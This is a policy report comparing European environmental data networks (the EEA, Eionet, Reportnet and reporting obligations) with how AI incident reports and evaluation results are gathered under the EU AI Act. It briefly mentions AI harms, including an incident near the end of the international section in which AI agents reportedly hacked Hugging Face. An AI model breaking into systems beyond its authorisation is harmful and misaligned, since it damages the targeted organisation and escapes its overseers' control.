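# Shared reporting infrastructure for national AI oversight bodies: lessons from European environmental data networks

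## Environmental reporting in Europe and the AI reporting problem

Pollution and AI failures both cross borders, but most of the public bodies that oversee them are national, and each keeps its records in its own way. European countries have worked on this problem for environmental data since the early 1990s. They send data on air, water, waste, wildlife and other subjects to the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU agency in Copenhagen that collects, checks and publishes the data. AI oversight bodies now face a similar job, because they have to gather comparable reports of harm from AI systems and comparable test results for AI models from many countries.

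In early 2026, a Russian attack on the Novodnestrovsk hydropower complex in Ukraine spilled oil into the Dniester, which flows into Moldova. Leena Ylä-Mononen, the EEA's executive director, wrote in March that the oil had affected the wider river basin and that the clean-up required close work with Romania, an EU member state. Officials in several countries needed to know where the oil was and how much there was. A reading from a Ukrainian laboratory helps a Moldovan water company only if both sides agree on what was measured, in which units, where and when.

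AI failures can spread faster than that. A company that sells one system in twenty countries can deliver the same fault to all of them on the same day. If the system goes wrong once in Portugal and once in Poland, each authority may log an isolated case under its own category, and nobody sees the pattern. The harms also vary widely. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list a $25.6 million financial scam, help with planning attacks with explosives and the accidental deletion of a company's code. All of these involved general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses, such as those behind chatbots. Wei and Heim also found that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

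### The European Environment Agency and Eionet

Environmental data usually begin as local measurements of air, water or wildlife. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of Reporting and Monitoring of EU Environment Policy* (2017) describes how the results pass through regional and national bodies to the EU institutions and then to the public. The European Environment Information and Observation Network (Eionet) connects the institutions along that path. According to its portal, its members are the European Environment Agency (EEA), some 400 national institutions and eight European topic centres. A topic centre is a consortium of expert bodies that the EEA pays to work on one theme for all countries. Each country also appoints a national focal point, the institution or team that serves as its main link with the EEA.

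The portal's figure of 40 countries is current. According to the European Environment Agency's *EEA and Eionet welcome Ukraine as a cooperating country*, the network has 32 member countries and eight cooperating countries. The members are the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The cooperating countries are Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Moldova (joined March 2026) and Ukraine (joined June 2026). Older documents give other totals. In 2017, when the United Kingdom still belonged, the Commission counted 33 members and six cooperating countries. The total is also a poor guide to how much each country reports. Ukraine is included, for example, but the EEA describes its work with the country as building the foundations for "future Eionet integration".

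### How environmental reporting grew

In 1985 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, started the CORINE programme, an experiment in collecting member states' environmental data and making them consistent. *Establishment of the European Environment Agency*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, traces the agency's databases back to CORINE.

Five years later, the Council of the European Communities made this work permanent. Its *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1210/90* (1990), of 7 May 1990, established the EEA and provided for the network. It made the agency responsible for collecting, processing and analysing environmental data, supplying uniform criteria for assessing them, and helping to make them comparable across Europe. The agency also had to publish a report on the state of the environment every three years. The regulation named eight priority fields, including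 air quality, water, waste, noise and hazardous chemicals, and required the agency to cover cross-border problems. It also opened the agency to countries outside the Community, which is why Norway and Moldova can belong.

The regulation would take effect the day after the governments decided where the agency would sit, and their decision took more than three years. They chose Copenhagen, and the regulation came into force at the end of 1993. The agency began work in early 1994, and Eionet started the same year.

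Meanwhile, the Council of the European Communities had turned to the reports that member states owed under individual environmental laws. Some directives required countries to report on how they had carried them out and others did not, and the intervals and contents of the reports varied by law. *Council Directive 91/692/EEC* (1991) put these reports on a common three-year cycle. The Commission later counted about 32 legal acts covered by the directive.

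The Commission, with the help of a committee, drafted a questionnaire and sent it to the member states six months before a three-year reporting period began. Each country had nine months after the period ended to answer, and the Commission then had another nine months to publish a report for the whole Community. The sectors started a year apart. The first period ran from 1993 to 1995 for water laws, from 1994 to 1996 for air pollution and industrial hazards, and from 1995 to 1997 for waste. For water, the questionnaire was therefore due in mid-1992, the national reports at the end of September 1996, and the Community report around the middle of 1997. Bathing water had a separate annual report so that swimmers would have recent information.

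In 2000 the EEA began to develop Reportnet, an online system for submitting and checking countries' data. Countries have used it since 2002, according to Eionet's *About Reportnet*. They first used it to send data to the EEA, and later also for some of the reports they must make to the Commission's environment department.

In 2007, the Water Information System for Europe opened, and reporting under the EU's water laws moved from paper to electronic form. The same year, the EU adopted the INSPIRE directive on spatial data, which are data tied to a location, such as the boundary of a nature reserve or the position of a monitoring station. INSPIRE set technical standards so that one country's map data would work with another's and users could find the data online. The European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements for spatial information infrastructure in the Union* summarises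 a 2025 proposal to remove some of the directive's technical requirements.

In 2018 the EEA began modernising Reportnet under the name Reportnet 3.0. In May of that year the European Parliament and the Council repealed Directive 91/692/EEC, which the Commission had found difficult to implement and increasingly obsolete.

### Incident reports and evaluation results

AI oversight draws on two kinds of information, incident reports and evaluation results. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Usage varies, and Wei and Heim, for example, count near misses as incidents. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union, requires companies to report a narrower category of events, called serious incidents.

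An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. A tester might check whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, or how often it gives wrong medical advice. Evaluations can find a problem before it harms anyone, whereas incident reports come afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls collecting incident reports "adverse event reporting" and lists its purposes as warning users, informing later regulation and developing good practice.

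Volunteers and civil society groups hold most of the public record of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and two similar projects, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database, filter and publish submissions from the public. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches the web for news reports and classifies them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) still attributes most of the reporting effort to voluntary initiatives. A database that relies on journalists and volunteers will miss incidents that companies keep to themselves. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the detail engineers would need to learn from a failure.

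Governments can require companies to fill that gap, but Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

The companies that build AI models hold most evaluation results. They test their models before release and decide how much to publish. Government AI institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, hold the results of their own tests. A few independent research groups also test models and hold some results.

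### Providers, national authorities and the AI Office

European law divides responsibility for AI among three kinds of body, and the division decides where a report goes.

The provider must submit the reports. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. It is usually a company, but the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also covers individuals and public authorities.

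Each EU country has national competent authorities that apply the AI Act, including a market surveillance authority that enforces the rules on products. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing.

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency like the EEA. Any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission, according to the text reproduced by Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities, under the article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the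 EU AI Act*.

Suppose a Dutch firm sells a program that screens job applications using another company's model, and the program causes a serious incident in Spain. The Dutch firm, as provider of the system, reports to the Spanish market surveillance authority. If the model is among the most powerful and contributed to the failure, the other company, as provider of the model, reports to the AI Office. Someone then has to notice that the two reports concern the same event.

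In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council changed this scheme through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that when one company makes both an AI system and the model it runs on, the AI Office alone now supervises the system and receives reports of serious incidents. The same rule applies to AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. If the Dutch firm had built its own model, the AI Office would receive the report instead of the Spanish authority.

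The new regulation also delayed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery or medical devices to 2 August 2028. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties. The obligations on general-purpose models, including reporting, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Compulsory reports on the most powerful models therefore already go to the AI Office, while the national authorities, the nearest equivalent to the national bodies in Eionet, do not yet receive compulsory reports on high-risk systems. The European Commission has published a draft template for the high-risk reports and is seeking to align its approach with the OECD's common reporting framework.

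### Earlier comparisons and the question for AI

Several authors have looked to other fields for models of AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim studied nine industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew lessons from incident databases in other sectors and proposed a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting under common standards. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows from how health agencies track outbreaks.

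Work on AI reporting mentions environmental monitoring only in passing. *AI Model Registries* (2024) names the US Environmental Protection Agency, along with the American drug and vehicle safety regulators, as an example of the direct monitoring that governments might one day apply to AI. Wei and Heim's pesticide case includes the same agency among the many bodies that share reports of poisoning and other harm. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI reporting with the EEA and Eionet, so the one here is based on the documents of the two systems.

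Existing comparisons mostly concern how a report gets from a company, worker or patient to an American agency, which leaves out much of what Europe needs to know. In the EU, 27 national administrations will hold many of the reports, and someone will have to combine them. Eionet has combined national data for more than thirty years, among countries with very unequal budgets and staff.

Long use in Eionet is weak evidence by itself that a part of the system would work for AI oversight. A part carries over only if whatever made it work for air or waste data also holds for AI incidents or evaluations. Likewise, a part that failed is a warning only if the cause of the failure is also present in AI. In Eionet, governments report mainly on the state of their own territory, whereas under the AI Act, companies report on the failures of their own products and may have commercial and legal reasons to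 report as little as they can.

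## The institutions: national contact points, expert centres and a central agency

Eionet has no single chain of command, because the countries appoint and pay most of its members, the EEA pays a few expert centres, and a board of national representatives decides what the EEA works on. The EU has set up bodies that do some of these jobs for AI, but not others.

### Who does what in Eionet

Each country nominates and funds its own national focal point, according to the EEA's *NFP role description* (2014). Most focal points sit in environment ministries or agencies. Ireland's is the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the Irish River Project's *European Environment Agency (EEA) and the EIONET* (2023). *Italian Eionet Network*, published by the national environmental research institute ISPRA, lists Italy's as a team of four at the institute, with one member as the primary contact.

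Much of a focal point's job is finding the right people in the country and getting answers from them. The EEA and the focal points have written rules for this (EEA, 2018). The EEA copies the focal point into every message it sends to the country's experts. When it invites experts to a meeting, the focal point decides who represents the country and whose travel costs the EEA will refund. Countries get at least a month to comment on a draft report, and the focal point tries to reply even if the country has no comments. For the regular datasets, the EEA sends out the deadline, format and delivery address at least six months ahead, and up to 18 months ahead if the requirements change a lot.

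The focal points started these rules themselves. Finland's focal point compiled the first version in May 2014, and the final version followed four and a half years later, in November 2018. The rules cover meetings and deadlines but not how a country organises its own experts.

Until the end of 2021, those experts worked as national reference centres. A country named an institution for each theme, such as agriculture or transport, based on its staff's knowledge of the subject. The reference centres gave the EEA data and technical advice, directly or through the focal point.

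Today's eight European topic centres (ETCs) write reports for the EEA and help countries supply data. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Environment Agency (EEA)* (2018), there were six between 2012 and 2016, covering air pollution and climate mitigation, climate adaptation, water, biodiversity, land, and waste. McAleavey, who headed a programme at the EEA, explained how the agency chooses the centres in *Preparing for new ETCs under the new strategy* (2020). The agency reviews the existing centres, calls for proposals and evaluates the bids. The management board then designates the winners.

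The evaluators thought the topic centres were one reason the EEA worked efficiently. The centres' partners are supposed to cover 10% of the cost of the work, and the EEA got their expertise for less than the market price. But the European Court of Auditors warned in 2016 that this way of awarding the work could limit competition, particularly on price. Some of the institutions most involved in the centres also served as focal points or had people on the management board, so they could help set the programme and then be paid to carry it out.

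The EEA's management board has one representative from each member country, two from the European Commission and two designated by the European Parliament. The executive director drafts the multi-annual and annual work programmes, consults the Commission and a scientific committee, and submits the drafts to the board for approval. The board also adopts the agency's budget. Representatives of the non-EU members, such as Norway and Türkiye, sit on the board without a vote, and the cooperating countries can attend as observers.

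Suppose the board approves a programme that includes a report on urban noise. The EEA plans the report and gives much of the work to a topic centre, which uses data the countries have sent in. The EEA then circulates a draft, and the focal point in each country finds the noise experts, who check the national figures and write comments. The EEA pays its own staff and the topic centre, while the countries pay for all the work of their experts and focal points.

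### Money and staff

The EU's core subsidy to the EEA stayed at EUR 36.3 million a year from 2012 to 2016, so it lost value to inflation. The non-EU members added about EUR 5.4 million a year. The rest came from grants and agreements for particular tasks, the largest of them for Copernicus, the EU's earth observation programme. Income from these grants and agreements rose from EUR 0.1 million in 2012 to EUR 8.8 million in 2016, which took the total budget to EUR 50.5 million.

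Over the same years the staff fell from 217 to 208. In 2016, 129 of them held permanent or temporary posts, 67 were on contracts and 12 were on loan from national bodies. Only about 11 worked on networking and partnerships, the budget heading that covers most of the work of maintaining Eionet.

Nobody keeps accounts of what the countries spend. The Commission's consultants estimated it at EUR 15 million a year but warned that this figure was very uncertain. With the EEA and the topic centres, the whole system came to about EUR 65 million. In the consultants' survey of focal points and reference centres, most respondents said they spent no more than 40 days on their Eionet duties.

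The wording of EU laws affected how much money the EEA got for new work. A 2013 regulation on monitoring greenhouse gases listed the EEA's tasks, and the agency supported that reporting in full. A later regulation on invasive species did not mention the EEA. The agency asked for more money to handle those reports, but the EU's budget authorities refused because the law gave it no role, and the agency did not take on the work. The EEA also stopped supporting reports under the drinking water law, and its management board never discussed that decision.

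Since then, the Commission has paid for some specific jobs, including EUR 3 million towards the new version of Reportnet. In 2025 the agency spent 100% of its budget and delivered 93% of its key reports, according to the EEA's *Consolidated annual activity report 2025*. But it still seems to be short of support staff. In January 2026 its executive director told the Bureau, the small group that prepares the board's decisions, that this shortage could delay payments, according to the EEA's record of the meeting.

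### What the 2018 evaluation found about the network

The Commission hired a consortium led by COWI, a Danish consultancy, to study the EEA and Eionet between mid-2012 and the end of 2016. The consultants read the agency's documents, ran three surveys and a public consultation, held workshops and wrote eight case studies. They interviewed 83 people, or 74 according to an annex of the same document.

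They found that Eionet was well established and did its job. Its meetings were regular and well attended, and participants found them useful. But the division of work between focal points and reference centres was not completely clear. The EEA's planning of consultations was hard to follow, and it kept no complete, easily accessible record of who attended meetings or what they discussed.

The confusion over roles looks fairly mild in the surveys. Most focal points and reference centres said they knew, at least to some extent, what each part of the network was for. However, a third did not know how useful the network's tools and systems were, and the consultants suspected that some had never heard of them. A large majority of board members met their focal point at least six times a year, but only 41% met their country's reference centres more than once a year.

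The network could also depend heavily on one person. The EEA's agriculture post was vacant for half of the evaluation period, which held back the whole group of national agriculture experts.

The countries had less say over the programme than the board's formal powers suggest. Only a quarter of the board members who answered felt to a large extent that they had real influence over priorities, although 80% thought they received enough information to comment on them. The board held no major discussion about which work to drop until a meeting at the end of the period. The evaluators attributed this partly to the EEA's meeting papers, which did not offer alternatives to choose between.

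These findings come mostly from insiders. The public consultation drew 51 responses, and most of those who answered its detailed questionnaire belonged to the EEA or Eionet. Only 18% of the Commission units the consultants surveyed replied. In 72% of the countries, at least one focal point or reference centre replied, but people who run a network and attend its meetings are likely to call the meetings useful. Most of the interviews and surveys took place in 2017, so people remembered recent events best. The consultants had no detailed record of what individual tasks cost and could not put a figure on the benefits, so their conclusion that Eionet was "very cost effective" is a judgement.

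The Commission was not neutral either, since it has two seats on the EEA's board, proposes the agency's subsidy and uses its data. The complaints about roles and planning are probably the most reliable part of the evaluation, because they came from people with reasons to defend the network and the focal points later endorsed them.

### The reform for 2022 to 2030

In December 2018, the management board asked Eionet to review how it could modernise. Two months later, the focal points sent the board a joint paper (Eionet, 2019). They welcomed the idea, asked to lead parts of the review, and recommended that it should "revisit and better communicate roles and tasks of Eionet actors". They also wanted the board to involve them when it set priorities.

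The review began in 2020, and the board endorsed a new structure in September 2021. Thirteen Eionet groups replaced the reference centres, which had been organised in 24 groups, according to *Eionet uusiksi* (2021), a presentation by the Finnish Environment Institute (Syke). The new groups cover broader subjects, such as food systems, or human health and the environment. Thematic groups within them deal with narrower topics like noise.

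Under the EEA's *Profiles of the Eionet Groups* (2021), each country should nominate at least one person to every group and thematic group, who officially represents both a country and an institution. Countries can also join temporary working groups on subjects that matter to them. The groups started work in January 2022. Italy, for example, appoints two to four experts to most groups. It now counts 12 groups and 16 thematic groups, plus working groups on the fairness of the green transition, Copernicus and planetary boundaries.

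The reform also separated data reporting from data analysis, which the reference centres had combined. Under the old system, the same experts might send in a country's water data and help the EEA interpret them. The new groups concentrate on shared analysis, which the EEA calls "knowledge". A national data flow coordinator now looks after the data deliveries, and the EEA planned separate working groups for the people who report the data. In Italy, the focal point team appoints the coordinator, who works with the national reporters and a data flow manager at the EEA. ISPRA says the new post is meant to keep data management clearly apart from the joint production of knowledge.

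Separating the coordinator from the experts makes sense because the two jobs are different. A scientist who can explain why nitrate levels have risen may have no control over the database that holds the measurements, and no time to chase five regional offices before a deadline. The coordinator also gives the EEA one person to call when a file is late. But the people who interpret the data may hear less about how the country collected them, and about whether a change in the figures reflects a change in the water or only in the method. In Italy, the coordinator is also supposed to work closely with the expert groups.

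The board wanted to do more than clarify roles. According to the EEA's *List of Decisions and Guidance, 93rd Management Board Meeting* (2021), the Bureau wanted a "real transformation that adds value". The board also agreed an updated list of core data flows. Its members promised to start mapping the resources that their countries devoted to Eionet, but did not promise to increase them. Although the EEA can redesign the groups, each country decides how many people to assign to them.

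It is hard to tell how well the reform has worked. The records from 2021 and 2022 mostly describe what its designers wanted, and the agency was already revising the strategy behind it in late 2025.

### The AI Act's version

The AI Act gives Europe a set of bodies a little like Eionet. The table matches each role in Eionet with its closest equivalent in AI oversight.

| Job | Who does it in Eionet | Closest AI body |
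|---|---|---|
| Main national contact | National focal point | Single point of contact |
| Delivering the country's data | National data flow coordinator | None |
| Exchange among national specialists | Eionet groups | Sub-groups of the AI Board |
| Technical work for all countries | European topic centres | None yet; EU testing support structures could do part of it |
| Central collection | EEA | AI Office |
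| Setting the programme | Management board | None; the AI Board only advises |
| Independent scientific advice | Scientific committee | Scientific Panel |

Article 70 of the Act requires each EU country to name at least one market surveillance authority and to make one such authority its single point of contact. The Commission publishes the list of contacts. The single point of contact resembles a focal point for AI, but it is a regulator that also answers questions from the public and other governments, whereas a focal point exists to coordinate. The Act does not make the single point of contact responsible for collecting data from the country's other authorities.

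The AI Act leaves AI in medical devices or machinery to the authorities that already supervise those products, and AI in banks largely to financial supervisors. One country could therefore have several offices receiving reports of serious incidents, each with its own forms and computer system. The Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of these incidents. Somebody will need to make sure that the notifications arrive complete and in the same format, but the Act does not create a national data flow coordinator to do this. A country could appoint one without changing the law, as Italy's focal point team did for environmental data.

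The AI Office is the closest equivalent to the EEA because it receives reports on the most powerful general-purpose models. But it also has powers that the EEA lacks. The Commission can demand information from a company, test its model, restrict the model's sale and fine the company. The 2018 evaluators found a widespread understanding at the EEA and in Eionet that nobody should use the agency's analysis directly to enforce the law. A company that reports an incident to the AI Office is reporting to a body that can punish it, while an Eionet expert who submits an awkward figure can expect a discussion about it.

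The Commission's legal powers alone have not given it a full picture of AI safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. A regulator with complete incident reports would already know the first two. The questions do not prove that the companies broke the reporting duty, since some incidents may have fallen outside it, but they suggest that the Commission was still gathering basic facts.

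The AI Board, like the EEA's management board, has one representative from each EU country, but it cannot adopt the AI Office's budget or work programme. It advises the Commission and the countries and helps them apply the Act consistently. According to Uuk, at the board's tenth meeting, in Brussels on 18 November 2026, the countries compared their experience of market surveillance and of enforcing the ban on certain AI practices, and the Commission presented a review of technological developments. The countries also endorsed new rules of procedure. Ireland chaired the meeting because it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, which rotates every six months. From the next meeting, due in early March, the board will have an elected chair who serves for two years.

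A longer term should help a chair with slow work. Eionet took more than four years to agree on its rules for meetings and deadlines, and a chair serving six months would have seen only a fraction of that process. The AI Board also has standing sub-groups, including one that brings together the market surveillance authorities. These sub-groups are the closest equivalent to the Eionet groups and a natural place to agree on a common way to record incidents.

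The Commission selects the independent experts who make up the Scientific Panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Its members speak for themselves, whereas members of an Eionet group represent a country and an institution. They can therefore be franker than a civil servant, but they cannot commit a ministry to supplying data. The panel is closer to the EEA's scientific committee, which gives opinions on the agency's work, than to a topic centre, which processes data and writes reports under contract.

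The Act also has an Advisory Forum for companies, researchers and civil society, which elected its two co-chairs on 16 November. Eionet has no such body, and industry groups and NGOs told the 2018 evaluators that they wanted to work more closely with the EEA.

Somebody would also have to do the work of the topic centres, which means cleaning up 27 countries' incident reports, finding the ones that describe the same event and helping smaller authorities with technical questions. The Act allows the Commission to designate EU testing support structures, which can test products and advise authorities, and such a body could do part of this work. There is also a gap in checking companies' claims. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves.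 They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

The EEA's experience with the invasive species law suggests that, if the EU wants the AI Office or a contracted centre to merge national reports, it would be safer to write both the task and its funding into the law. Otherwise, the work will compete with the office's other tasks, and the budget authorities will have a reason to refuse more staff.

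### Beyond the EU

The EEA includes countries outside the EU, but they pay on different terms. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein pay a share of the EU subsidy in proportion to their economies. Switzerland pays the subsidy divided by the number of EU countries, about EUR 1.3 million a year when there were 28. Türkiye pays a fixed sum of about EUR 3.1 million. In return, they get expert advice, a seat on the board and inclusion in the same datasets as EU countries. The 2018 evaluators criticised the lack of a single set of rules for what non-EU countries must pay and report.

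Some non-EU members told the evaluators that they could belong to the EEA only if they saw it as independent of the EU's institutions. The same concern would make it harder to turn the AI Office into a hub that extends beyond the EU, because countries such as the UK or Canada would have to send sensitive information about AI companies to another government's regulator.

The main international forum for government testing of AI is a network of AI institutes that started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects its focus on how to test models.

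The network has no power to collect information. Each institute gets its information from AI companies, often because the companies have agreed to let it test their models, and then decides what to share with the others. Members have run joint tests, but no treaty obliges them to submit their results. The network resembles a set of reference centres without focal points or a central agency with its own budget like the EEA. The EU is unusual among its members because the Commission can legally require a company to hand over information about a model. The Commission may not be able to pass that information to the other members, since much of it would be commercially confidential.

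Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The companies would supply the information voluntarily, and the call sets no deadlines. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alerts from the companies that signed could still be useful to a regulator, but nobody could use them to count incidents, because a month with few alerts might mean only that companies had not reported their incidents.

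The open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to support the Technology Stability Board, an international body proposed by Canada. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for risks to the financial system. That board relies on its members to collect data from banks and to carry out its non-binding recommendations. If the AI version worked in the same way, national authorities would gather reports from AI companies and pass some of them on, much as Eionet's members do, and the board could only try to persuade a country that sent nothing. A board that took reports straight from companies would need a treaty or matching national laws.

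The broadest proposal comes from the United Nations. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call has no legal force, and governments would have to decide who does the overseeing and whether companies or states would send in the data. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's job is to assess existing research, not to receive incident reports.

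Henna Virkkunen, the EU Commissioner responsible for technology, is also pursuing a global deal through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She has warned that incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. But a year is very little time to design an institution. The EEA's founders needed more than three years just to choose its host city.

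## Reporting duties: how they are written, listed and cut back

Much of the data that national authorities send to the EEA is required by law. A law that creates a reporting obligation has to specify who reports, what they report, when, in what form and to whom. The EU's bathing water directive is a fairly complete example. By 31 December each year, every EU country must send the Commission its test results and a quality rating for each official bathing site. The EEA runs the process, from receiving the files to publishing the results.

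If a law leaves one of the five open, officials have to settle it later or accept the consequences. Without a fixed form, for example, 27 countries can send 27 differently organised documents, and someone has to read them all before anyone can compare the countries.

### The Reporting Obligations Database

The EEA lists these duties in a public Reporting Obligations Database. It covers the reports countries must make to international organisations, so it includes duties under UN treaties as well as EU law. An entry normally gives the law behind the duty, the body that receives the report, how often the report is due and the next deadline, with a link to the instructions. A national focal point can use the database as a calendar of the reports its country must submit.

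In 2017 the European Commission counted 181 reporting obligations in the EU's environmental laws, but the list had separate entries for only 69 of them. Many of the missing ones were one-off duties, such as telling the Commission which authority is in charge, or duties triggered by an event, and the Commission saw little value in listing these. Others were missing because they belong to another body, such as the European Chemicals Agency.

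Leaving event-driven duties out of a calendar makes sense, because the events have no set dates and may never happen. But nearly all AI incident reports are event-driven. A list of AI duties would have to record the event that triggers each report and the number of days allowed after it. No official body seems to keep such a list across countries, so a company whose model fails in several countries has to work out whom to tell.

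### The end of the three-year questionnaires

The 1991 directive on environmental reports tried to set the timing and form of reporting under many laws at once, using three-year questionnaires. The system was slow. Even if everyone met the deadlines, some of the information would have been more than four years old by the time the first Community report on water was due.

The Commission gave four reasons for the directive's decline. Legislators kept revising individual environmental laws, often taking their reporting rules out of the common system. Information technology changed radically, and the EEA began to help with reporting. Governments and the public also came to need more timely information that they could compare across borders.

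The first reason is probably the most useful for AI. The common cycle eroded in the 1990s without anyone deciding to abandon it, because each new law included a reasonable exception. The repeal came only in 2018, two years after the Commission proposed it, and by then many of the questionnaires had long served no purpose. A common schedule for AI reports could erode in the same way if every revision of a product safety or banking law adds its own version.

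### The 2017 fitness check

A fitness check is an EU review of whether a group of laws still works. The Commission began this one because many people thought countries were reporting information nobody needed while useful information went uncollected. Its environment department ran the review, and three consultancies wrote a supporting study, *Support to the Fitness Check of monitoring and reporting obligations* (Rayment, Haines and colleagues, 2017).

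The reviewers went through the laws the department was responsible for. They kept 58 and set aside six, mostly because those six did not require countries to report. For each reporting obligation in the 58 laws, they recorded the content, timing and format. They compared these records with the EEA's database and asked the officials in charge of each law to check them. They also published a draft, held four workshops between November 2015 and December 2016, and ran a public consultation.

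The scope of the review affects its results. The reviewers left out climate and energy laws, which other departments handle, and statistics that Eurostat collects under its own laws. They also left out the cost of measuring the environment, reasoning that countries would need to test their rivers whether or not they reported the results to Brussels.

Of the 181 obligations, 82 required regular reports and 99 were one-off or depended on an event. Waste laws accounted for 57 of the obligations, water laws for 28 and air laws for 22. Among the regular reports, the largest group was annual, but more than half had cycles longer than two years, and some were due only every six years. According to the reviewers, long cycles reduce the work, but ministry staff may forget how to do it between reports.

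Staff who handle AI incidents could have the same problem. An authority in a small country might receive only a few reports of serious incidents a year, each about a different type of product.

Text, such as a description of measures a country had taken, was the main content of 138 of the obligations. The other 43 called mainly for figures or map data. About two thirds of the obligations dealt with how governments had responded to a problem, and far fewer with the state of the environment itself. The Commission's staff found text harder to analyse, partly because it arrived in many languages. Incident reports will also be largely text, because the reasons a system failed have to be explained in words.

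Almost half of the obligations had no required format. Most of these were one-off or event-driven, and only 19 of the 82 regular reports lacked one. For 124 obligations, more than two thirds of the total, countries had no electronic system for submitting the information, 15 years after Reportnet opened. Many of the 124 were probably minor notices that would not have justified building a form.

The EEA managed the whole process for 19 obligations. For another 11, it provided Reportnet for delivering files and the Commission did the rest, often by hiring consultants. The environment department handled 38 of the reporting processes that ended in a published report. It usually lacked the languages or technical knowledge to deal with substantial reports itself, so a law could require reports to be sent to a body that needed outside help to read them.

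The reviewers also asked what the reports were for. Respondents to the consultation gave the highest score, 8.8 out of 10, to proving that countries comply with EU law and the lowest, 7.3, to showing how well the laws perform, including their costs and benefits.

#### The cost estimate

The Commission put the cost of all this reporting at roughly EUR 22 million a year. National authorities and businesses accounted for about EUR 13 million, the EEA for about EUR 4.5 million and the environment department for about EUR 5 million. (The parts add up to EUR 22.5 million.)

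The reviewers estimated the working time for each report, multiplied it by the reporting frequency and average earnings, and added 25% for overheads. For example, if a yearly report took 40 working days in each of 28 countries, at EUR 250 a day, it would cost EUR 350,000 a year including overheads. They sorted the laws into bands because they did not trust the exact figures.

Two laws, on packaging waste and electrical waste, each cost more than EUR 1 million a year in reporting. Both require reports from large numbers of businesses. Another 25 cost between EUR 100,000 and EUR 1 million, typically because countries had to compile detailed information that they should already have had. The rest cost less, and five no longer required any reports.

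The true total is probably higher than EUR 22 million. The environment department's figure covers outside contractors but none of its own staff, and the EEA's figure includes only some staff. The cost bands for individual laws leave out EU-level IT systems. The reviewers made no allowance for inefficient countries, or for federal ones where many regional bodies handle the same report. Much of the data came from conversations with experts, who may have understood the questions differently. The start-up year can also cost far more than the average year. Setting up the systems for the 2016 reports under the main water law probably cost several million euros.

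The Commission thought a more precise estimate would be very hard to make and would not change its conclusions. That seems fair for the costs, since even double the estimate would be tiny beside the EUR 297 billion that EU countries spent on environmental protection in 2014. The claim that the costs were proportionate is weaker, because the reviewers could not quantify the benefits, the public consultation drew only 150 responses, and only four countries tried to coordinate their input.

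The estimate is not much use for forecasting the cost of AI reporting. It covers the cost of passing on information that authorities mostly already hold, while a company reporting an AI incident may first have to find out what went wrong, which could take its engineers weeks. But a company with no incidents would have nothing to report.

### Cutting duties back

The EU had already begun to cut and merge reports before the fitness check ended. In 2013 countries began to combine their reports on the two main nature laws, which cover birds and habitats. A law on industrial emissions replaced seven older directives and removed about half of their reporting requirements. For waste, the Commission proposed to drop countries' three-yearly reports on how they had carried out the laws, and expected this to save 75 working days per country. In 2019 the Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation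 that aligned the reporting rules in ten environmental laws.

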